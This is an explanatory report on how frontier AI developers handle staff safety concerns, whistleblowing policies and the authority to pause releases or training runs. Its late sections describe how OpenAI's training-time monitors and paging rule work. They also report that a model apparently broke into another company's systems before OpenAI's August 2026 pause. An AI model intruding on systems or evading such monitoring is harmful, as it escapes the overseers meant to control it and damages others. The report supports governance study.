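The restriction to RSP breaches matters because Anthropic now has two safety frameworks. It published the second, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, that the RSP "remains our voluntary safety policy". The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the RSP sets no danger thresholds. Suppose an engineer discovers that the company has misdescribed its cyberattack testing under the compliance framework. This might break the law, but the published reporting policy wouldn't cover it unless it also breached the RSP.

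Anthropic has a broader Safety and Compliance policy for other concerns. In December 2025, AIWI said the company's policies on matters outside the RSP were not yet public. The Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, has only a short summary of how staff can raise safety concerns. They can use an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, or the anonymous RSP channel.

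Anthropic's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) suggest that its unpublished internal rules are broader than its published policy. The company said it covered credible safety concerns even if they might not involve a breach of a specific policy, as well as pressure to suppress concerns and misleading statements to regulators or the public. It said it also protected former employees, contractors and research partners, and people who went to outsiders after internal channels had failed. Outsiders can't check the rules' wording or conditions, and the answers predate the 2026 revision.

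It is also unclear which outside workers can use the RSP channel. Anthropic wrote the policy specifically for employees and board members, but AIWI thought it also seemed to include research partners and organisations that evaluate models. AIWI said it would ask Anthropic to clarify.

Anthropic guarantees anonymity only for reports made through the hotline tool, not for emails to the Integrity and Compliance team. As at OpenAI, the details of a report made through the tool may still identify its author. The employee who tried the hotline acknowledged this and had no solution beyond the company's promise not to retaliate.

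AIWI also cited SEC figures on people who first report internally. These people accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, but also for 75% of its successful whistleblower cases in 2021.

Anthropic redacts the alternative recipients for reports in the public copy of the policy, possibly to spare them unwanted mail, so outsiders can't judge how independent they are of the RSO and the CEO. A former employee who wants to avoid the RSO may not be able to tell from that copy who else would receive the report.

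Anthropic tells employees who suffer retaliation to contact their manager or their People Partner, who handles personnel matters. If the manager is the one retaliating, that leaves only the People Partner. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the company said it had penalties for retaliation and a documented procedure for investigating complaints. It did not claim to offer specific remedies such as reinstatement or compensation.

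The employee may be able to bypass the manager. Anthropic promises in the RSP to protect people who report breaches, so punishing someone for reporting one would also breach the RSP. The employee could report the punishment through the hotline, and the board would hear about it in the next quarterly update.

AIWI praised Anthropic for committing to monitor compliance with the policy and to have it reviewed internally and externally. AIWI considered this a first among frontier AI companies, although it had no details of what Anthropic would measure. Koch also wanted the company to publish statistics on how many people use the channel and what happens to their reports. Anthropic had informally shared some information about usage during a review of the RSP with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Version 2.2 included a promise to release such information periodically, but version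 3.4 does not, so staff may have little evidence of how earlier reporters fared.

### Refusing work that would breach the RSP

Anthropic's policy protects employees who refuse work that they reasonably believe would breach the RSP. OpenAI protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but leaves it unclear what happens if they are mistaken. Anthropic's wording is better on this point because an engineer can be wrong about a breach and still have had good reason to suspect one.

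The protection is less certain than it looks, because the policy defines "protected activity" as activity that the law protects. Breaking a voluntary framework is often legal, so most American whistleblower laws wouldn't apply. In 2024 an Anthropic employee wrote that it wasn't clear why a government would get involved in a private organisation's voluntary commitments. Anthropic stated that it considered internal reports of RSP breaches legally protected, but AIWI couldn't tell from the published policy which law Anthropic was relying on.

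An engineer might refuse to help finish a risk assessment because the team has skipped the internal feedback that the RSP requires. Skipping that step probably breaches the RSP without breaking any law. On a narrow reading, the policy protects the refusal only if a statute already does, so it gives this engineer no extra protection. On a broader reading, Anthropic has committed to protecting refusal whatever the law requires.

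An ordinary employee would probably understand the clause in the broader way. The RSP gives that reading some support, because its promise to protect people who report concerns from retaliation doesn't mention the law. But the promise doesn't mention people who refuse, so here too the engineer would be safer reporting first.

Even the broader reading might not help in court, since Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's, may not be legally binding. The clause still has some value inside the company, because an engineer can show it to a manager who calls the refusal insubordination, and HR would have to explain why the company was ignoring its own written rule.

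### Fewer rules about when to stop

Version 3.0 of the RSP changed what an employee can report as a breach. Under version 2.2, once a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to put them in place or use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. It also had to pause the training of comparable or stronger models until its security met the standard. An engineer could check whether Anthropic was following these rules by comparing the test results with the safeguards.

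These rules allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but they were precise enough that even small failures counted as breaches. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company found these lapses in its own review and judged that they posed minimal risk.

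In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It doesn't commit to following the recommendations alone. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months. The practical difference for someone considering a report is roughly this:

| What the engineer notices | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
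|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a danger threshold and the company continues without the safeguards it has called for | A breach, unless interim measures give the same assurance | Not necessarily a breach; Anthropic commits to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| The company weakens its existing ASL-3 protections | A breach, if the model still needs them | Probably a breach, since Anthropic says it will maintain or improve them |
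| The company misses a goal in its safety roadmap | No roadmap existed | Not a breach, as long as the company reports the miss |
| The case for continuing rests largely on what competitors are doing, and the board hasn't approved it | No equivalent approval rule | A breach |

The last rule also requires approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic still commits to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. A junior engineer could rarely establish either condition from inside one company.

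Anthropic says it made the change mainly because the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of specific safeguards for future models too rigid.

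The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if it would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had advocated the changes, thought the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and called flexibility the new version's fundamental principle.

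An Anthropic employee replied to similar criticism online that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. The employee thought that following version 2 would not have led to good outcomes. When asked what would count as a serious violation of version 3, the employee gave examples that included knowingly misleading content in a Risk Report, hiding too much from external reviewers, and retaliating against someone who reported a breach.

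These are real breaches that an engineer might well discover, but most concern how Anthropic documents and approves its decisions. The old rules gave junior staff a clearer way to argue that the company had to stop, although Anthropic may be right that those rules would have made the world less safe.

The new version does give staff more to read. Under version 2.2, most employees received summaries of the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic now gives all staff with regular clearance minimally redacted Risk Reports, and gives at least 200 employees the complete reports. For a few months in 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete reports, but Anthropic narrowed access in July, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

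### The cut-short test and the risky release at Anthropic

If the false claim about the test in version A is in a Risk Report, the RSP channel fits well, because Anthropic has committed to document its evaluations and their results in those reports. The engineer should report the claim to someone other than the RSO, who approved the Risk Report. If the RSO knew about the shortened test, the engineer's report concerns the RSO's conduct and must go to a board member. The engineer can also refuse to repeat the claim in the next Risk Report if they reasonably believe that doing so would breach the RSP.

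The reporting route is less clear if the false claim concerns a test that only the Frontier Compliance Framework covers. The engineer would then have to rely on the unpublished internal policy or the law.

In version B, the release doesn't breach the RSP, however reckless the engineer thinks it is, because the CEO and the RSO have the final judgement under the RSP. The refusal clause doesn't help either, since the engineer has no reason to believe that anyone has broken the RSP. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised staff ways to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall risk of its models. Version 3.4 doesn't repeat that promise, although the general forum may serve the same purpose.

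The engineer's best opportunity may be to give feedback when Anthropic collects it internally on each draft Risk Report. The CEO and the RSO receive this feedback before they approve the report and must then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whereas at OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's committee. However, Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, so the feedback could come after the model is public.

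Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists. This would apply to the engineer if they resigned over the decision.

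## What Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers tell their staff

Of nine leading AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published their policies for reporting concerns, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and the French company Mistral say they have rules for whistleblowers but haven't published them in full. The institute found no policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. The index was released in July 2026 and uses evidence from before 3 June.

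Outsiders, including people deciding whether to take a job at one of these companies, have to rely on codes of conduct and on what the companies have told the institute in its surveys:

| Developer | What outsiders can read | Does it cover AI safety? | May contractors use it? | Is there an anonymous route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | Code of conduct | Yes, by its survey answers | Yes | Yes, by its survey answers |
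| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Yes, by its survey answers | Yes, by its survey answers | Planned for AI risks |
| xAI | A short statement about reports to government | Only breaches of law, by its latest answers | No, by its July 2025 answers | Yes, by its latest answers |
| Alibaba | Code of ethics | Not specifically | Unclear | None stated |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for "users" |
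| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing found | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The index doesn't grade Microsoft. The institute mentions Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems and publish yearly statistics. The institute didn't examine whether Microsoft's channels handle AI safety concerns, accept anonymous reports or are available to contractors.

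### What the companies have disclosed

In its code of conduct, Google tells employees and its extended workforce where to take concerns, and promises not to retaliate. It went further in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025), saying that staff could report breaches of its safety framework, pressure to suppress concerns, misleading statements to outsiders, and credible safety concerns that may not involve a breach of any specific policy. That last category apparently gives a right to report to the engineer in version B, who thinks a release is reckless although everyone has followed the rules. The institute didn't ask whether staff could refuse work or delay a release.

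Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal. In 2026 it told the institute that it was also developing a procedure for AI risks. Employees would be able to report, anonymously if they wished, breaches of Meta's safety framework or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. The wording closely follows California's SB 53. All reports would reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an engineer's complaint about a decision by the Chief AI Officer would go to that officer. The institute gave Meta no points on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

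xAI has said publicly that employees can take "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. Its survey answers changed a lot within four months. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its policy protected only current employees, offered no anonymous reporting, and required management's approval before an investigation could start. But it also said the policy covered credible safety concerns that broke no specific rule. In November, xAI said that it accepted anonymous reports and that investigators could act independently, but the only subject it listed was breaches of law. The July answers would cover the engineer in version B, and the November answers would not. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or a different person may have filled in the form. Outsiders can't check, and xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey.

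In its code of ethics, Alibaba directs employees to report breaches of law, the code or company policy to a Compliance Officer, and promises not to retaliate. According to the institute, China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, so an employee may have little besides that promise to rely on. In 2021 an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The institute says the company had already ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but later dismissed her too, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. The case might well discourage an engineer there from relying on the promise, though it had nothing to do with AI.

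Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in all three surveys. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report problems or suspected fraud, so it is unclear whether employees can use the channel too.

### Is an unpublished policy a weak one?

The institute scores openness and quality separately. It bases openness on how much of a policy outsiders can read, including who may report, what they may report and how the company investigates. It judges quality by marking 29 items from 0 to 10. Most of these come from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some additions for AI. The institute also examines how each company has treated people who spoke up.

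The Future of Life Institute applied these tests to eight companies in November 2025, before it added Mistral. At that point only OpenAI had a public policy. The institute relied on survey answers for most of what it knew about xAI's policy and for its details of Google's investigations and confidentiality rules. Fortune (2025) reported that, of the five American companies, only Meta hadn't answered the survey, so the institute graded Meta from public documents. Max Tegmark of the institute cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as a sign of progress, although Google had described the policy only in the survey.

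Google's unpublished policy scored 5.6 for quality in 2026, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. Meta's scored 4.7, xAI's 1.0, and Alibaba's and Mistral's 0.5 each. DeepSeek and Z.ai got 0. Google's score suggests that a company can have a fairly good policy without publishing it, but the comparison is shaky because the institute graded Google on its survey answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic mainly on their published policies.

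In 2025 all three companies told the institute that they fully protected employees who took serious concerns outside the company. The question mentioned journalists as well as regulators. In 2026 the institute scored the companies on protection for responsible disclosure to the media, giving Google 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. OpenAI's published policy lists only government bodies as outside recipients for most staff, so its survey answer overstated the protection it offers. Google's answer may have done the same, but there is no public policy to compare it with.

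The institute gives 0 when it has no evidence, so missing information lowers scores. DeepSeek might have no policy, or one that nobody outside the company has seen. A score can also be doubtful when the document is public. OpenAI got 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although its Integrity Line offers this.

A reasonable policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Only Meta got any points for training staff and managers to use the system, and it got full marks. But it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute gave Meta 0 on whether it exempts safety disclosures from such agreements.

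### The "publish your policies" campaign

In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. According to AIWI's launch post, *Call on AI Companies*, only OpenAI had published its policy.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) asked for two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes its full policy, including deadlines, appeals and whether individuals can enforce their rights. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how they ended and how many people complained of retaliation. AIWI warned on its campaign page, *AI Companies*, that a company could score well for openness even if its policy was poor or its figures showed that retaliation had occurred.

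More than 20 organisations supported the call, including Transparency International and the Future of Life Institute. The AI Whistleblower Initiative had also contributed to the whistleblowing research in the institute's summer 2025 index, as it announced in *INSIDE AI #16*. The two groups' findings therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

The companies have responded unevenly since the launch:

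- Anthropic published its policy on RSP breaches in December 2025.
- OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026.
- Meta began answering the institute's survey, but keeps its policy internal.
- Google told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed.
- xAI and Mistral still had no public policy in the 2026 index.

In June 2026, AIWI's table still marked Anthropic as falling short of Level 1. The table may have been out of date, or AIWI may have been waiting for Anthropic to publish the rest of its rules, since it had described the published policy as partial. No company had reached Level 2. Karl Koch told Transformer that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

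Companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. In July 2025 xAI's whole explanation was that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". Meta said in 2026 that all its personnel could read its policy and that its code of conduct contained a summary. Google has pointed to its code of conduct as its public policy and acknowledged that it also has several internal ones. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

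These answers leave out job applicants, who might want to read the rules to compare employers, and former staff, who might need to know whether the policy still protects them. An Anthropic employee raised two drawbacks in 2024, staff time and the risk of misreading. Both are real but modest, especially for companies that already publish long safety frameworks.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) argues that whistleblowing policies contain procedures and guarantees, not trade secrets. It points out that companies such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. In the campaign's press release, AIWI (2025) also argued that public feedback would improve the policies.

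AIWI says it has good reason to believe that several AI companies' internal policies violate the EU's whistleblowing directive, but it hasn't publicly named the companies or set out the evidence. If it is right, those companies have another reason to keep their policies private, because publishing them could expose the violations.

### What staff know about their channels

AIWI says on the campaign page that it has evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' whistleblowing policies. The evidence comes from interviews with current and former insiders, including contractors, and from an anonymous survey. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its network and later publicly asked for responses.

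Koch gave some early results in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, while the survey was still open:

- 55% of respondents didn't know about their company's whistleblowing policy, although the company claimed to have one.
- The vast majority had received no training on it.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether a risk was serious.
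- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.
- More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

Koch didn't say how many people responded, so 55% could mean 11 people out of 20. AIWI also didn't draw a random sample, and it is hard to tell which way that skews the results. People in AIWI's network may know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues, in which case ignorance could be more common across the industry than the survey suggests. Or people who distrust their employer may have been more likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that some staff don't know about channels their employers claim to offer, but it can't establish how common this is across the industry or at any one company.

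AIWI has published no percentages on understanding or trust, so the evidence on both is thinner. Koch said staff at one company seemed confused about whether they could take a concern to the board. One respondent expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" and thought these more likely than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took part in whistleblowing training. People in that position can read a public policy at home without anyone at work finding out.

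The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has since started a second survey with Coventry University, covering awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate the concerns staff raise. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To filter out impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer and checks for contradictory responses. These checks can help confirm who is answering, but participation is still voluntary. AIWI has promised a report but won't rank or compare the companies, so the results won't help an engineer decide which employer's channel to trust.

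The companies could collect better evidence themselves by surveying all their staff. As good practice, the Future of Life Institute suggests at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. Koch said in the podcast that he knew of no frontier AI company that regularly told even its own employees how many reports it had received and what the outcomes were.

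## Who can stop a release or a training run

A concern can stop a release only if it reaches someone with the power to do so. At OpenAI that is the CEO or someone the CEO designates, at Anthropic it is the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and at Google DeepMind it is an internal launch forum. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's gives junior employees a veto, and there is no public evidence that Google DeepMind does. Junior staff come closest to having a right to stop work at OpenAI, where an alert from a monitoring system can require on-call teams to pause a model's training or testing.

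### When companies say they would stop

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of 12 published safety frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Meta, for instance, commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company can't reduce the risk. METR's count includes an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic has since loosened its rules on pausing.

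Somebody still has to judge whether a model has met the conditions, and the evidence may not settle it. When Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite, it said that some models had clearly approached a danger threshold, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed it. Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Two careful people could reach opposite conclusions from evidence like this, so the outcome can depend on which of them has the authority to decide.

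### Who decides at each company

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence? | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff who evaluate the model |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Staff and usually trusted outsiders, who comment on the draft | The Responsibility and Safety Council, among others |
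| Who decides? | The CEO or someone the CEO designates | The CEO and the RSO | The Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule them? | The board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation | Unclear |
| Does anyone below executive level have a power to stop work? | Teams on call are expected to pause some flagged activity during training and testing | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | No public evidence of one |

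OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has more influence than its name suggests. Under the Preparedness Framework, it approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm and decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. Its chair makes the group's final decisions and, if a severe risk develops quickly, works with leadership on an immediate response. But leadership can reject the SAG's recommendations, and OpenAI expects the group to keep them as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

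The framework doesn't require leadership to wait for a review by the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) before releasing a model, and only the full board can reverse a decision. According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee how the company manages large-scale risks for the purposes of EU law.

Anthropic comes closest to requiring a safety officer's sign-off. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company will respond. The RSO also approves decisions about developing and deploying models, so the RSO could presumably block a release by withholding approval. However, Anthropic doesn't explain in the RSP what happens if the RSO and the CEO disagree, and the RSO is an executive,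 so junior staff don't hold this power.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the CEO and the RSO have approved it. But if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must each approve the report too, so either can veto it. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. The RSP doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. If the CEO and the RSO do, they control whether the board and the Trust have a veto.

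In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to require an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic, but it wouldn't automatically stop a release. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and they may receive it up to a week after the board does, so the review could easily come out after the release decision.

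Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). A separate AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two more councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president Helen King, checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams working on them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads the AGI Safety Council.

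Executives lead both of these councils, and it isn't clear which body would prevail if a council objected to a launch that the forum wanted to approve. Google DeepMind added a governance section to version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

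### Powers below executive level

Some staff can interrupt work without having authority over releases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for security staff to be on call around the clock to detect and respond to incidents. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also has response teams that investigate and contain AI safety incidents, and an employee's warning is one way they can learn of an incident. Containing an incident could well mean cutting off a model's network access, although neither document assigns that power to a named role.

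An engineer can also delay a change or an access request by declining to approve it. OpenAI wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to require several people to authorise access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. These controls protect against theft and tampering. If an engineer withheld approval because a release seemed reckless, a manager could presumably ask someone else to approve the request.

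The clearest power to stop work is in a company statement, not in a safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. Detectors examine the model's internal activity every time it produces a token, a short piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These review what the model has done and any of its reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

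If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, the default is to stop when in doubt. An engineer doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous, and would be following instructions by pausing a very expensive training run. That may protect the engineer better than a general promise not to retaliate, because a manager would find it hard to call the pause insubordination.

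The rule is still narrower than a full right to stop work or a release. It applies only when a monitor raises an alert, so an engineer who is worried about something the monitor missed can't use it. It covers the flagged activity but not the release of the model. OpenAI doesn't specify how senior the people on call must be, whether an executive can overrule them during the 30 minutes, or who may restart the work. Some of the people on call are probably junior, since companies often give ordinary engineers this duty, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

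### What happened in August 2026

In summer 2026 OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different reasons, and news reports often treated them as a single pause.

The first stop came immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI blocked its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then checked each job before letting it resume.

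OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. It didn't publish exact dates, but later said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI staff were evaluating an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused any work with Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model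 citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company announced the hold on 18 August and restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It didn't say when the hold began. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

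OpenAI credits the evidence to "internal evaluations" and expert assessments, without naming anyone. It later described some of this work in detail. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the company's previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. Junior staff may well have run some of these tests or noticed that the public test was unreliable, but OpenAI doesn't say who did what.

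An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*, 2026). A junior evaluator's findings would probably pass through one of those leaders.

OpenAI's statements attribute the model's rating to "us" and "we". Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should have reviewed the evidence and recommended a rating. OpenAI didn't mention the group in its statements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, but the SAG may still have done this work.

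Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, announced on X that "we have paused some frontier RL training" (RL is reinforcement learning). OpenAI didn't identify who ordered the pause or who approved the restart on 28 August. The framework leaves final decisions to the CEO or a designee, so Altman or someone acting for him probably made both decisions. The board could have reversed either one, but none of the three statements mentions the board.

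OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a commitment to pause. But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August it allowed work that met the new security requirements to continue, and after the two-week pause it continued with smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

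OpenAI could argue that it had not yet concluded that Astra was at Critical, only that it couldn't rule this out. That defence is rather weak, because OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework that it had sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI could also argue that it had already announced stricter controls, but this defence depends on whether the controls announced on 7 August met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was still planning the update.

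An engineer could therefore have argued in good faith that OpenAI was breaking its own rule by continuing to train Astra. The framework lets any employee report such a concern, and the SAG and leadership would presumably have had to interpret the rule. The engineer had no power to halt the remaining work in the meantime.

Junior staff could also contribute through the engineering work the pause created, which was extensive. OpenAI had to isolate training jobs from the internet, remove shared services that might be vulnerable and move jobs to safer environments. Staff doing this work could discover that a job wasn't ready to resume. The company's leadership still decided when to resume the largest run, and an engineer who thought 28 August was too early could only raise a concern.

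### The case for leaving the decision to executives

When one person is responsible for a release, the board, regulators and the public know whom to blame if it goes wrong. If hundreds of employees could each veto a release, it would be harder to tell who was responsible. Employees might also assume that a release was safe because none of their colleagues had blocked it.

This argument is stronger if the company names the decision-maker. OpenAI's framework does, but its statements about the August pause don't, so outsiders can only infer that Altman was responsible for the pause and the restart.

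Executives also usually see more evidence than one engineer does. This matters because even a strong result from a single test may mean little, as Anthropic found with its biology tests.

A third reason is security. If any employee could stop a training run, someone could do it by mistake, out of spite, or on behalf of a competitor. An attacker who stole an employee's account could do the same. Companies already try to limit how much damage one insider can do. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls strict enough to restrain even its most privileged technical staff and the CEO.

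That recommendation is also a reason not to give one executive too much power. At OpenAI, more than one person should approve a change to critical infrastructure, but the CEO or a designee, acting alone, can accept the remaining risk of a release. The board can reverse the decision, but only if it learns of the problem and acts in time.

A mistaken pause wastes time and computing power, whereas a mistaken release could do permanent harm. OpenAI includes a danger in its main categories only if the severe harm it could cause would be felt at once or become impossible to prevent. For dangers like these, a few unnecessary delays may be worth accepting. But delays can also set back safety work. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment jobs to its new environments first, which suggests that the August restrictions had held up some safety research.

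### The case against

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release also need it to make money. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced its pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The CEO has to weigh the expense and delays against a danger that may never occur.

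Anthropic acknowledges the same tension in its RSP, where it says safety work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities and may require sacrifices from several parts of the company. It presents its public safety goals partly as a way to make sure this work gets done. OpenAI's safety advisers have little independence from commercial pressure, because leadership appoints every SAG member and can decline to reappoint them after a year.

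The August pause is the best evidence that executives will sometimes stop anyway. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a positive sign and a possible guide for other companies. She argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and said more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, junior staff had some influence over the decision because the company needed them.

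But Freedman also told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to check a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI set the standard for resuming its largest run and decided for itself that it had met it. It also acted after one of its models had broken into another company's systems, so the case shows less about how leadership would respond to a warning before any harm.

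Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two companies' models and safeguards differ, so both may have been right. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether OpenAI was too cautious or Anthropic too confident.

Many objections to an employee veto are weaker against a right to call a temporary stop. If an engineer could delay a release for a few days, executives would still make the final decision with all the evidence. OpenAI already accepts a version of this right in its paging rule, which lets people pause costly work before they have complete information. To limit abuse, the rule requires an alert first and restricts the pause to the flagged activity.

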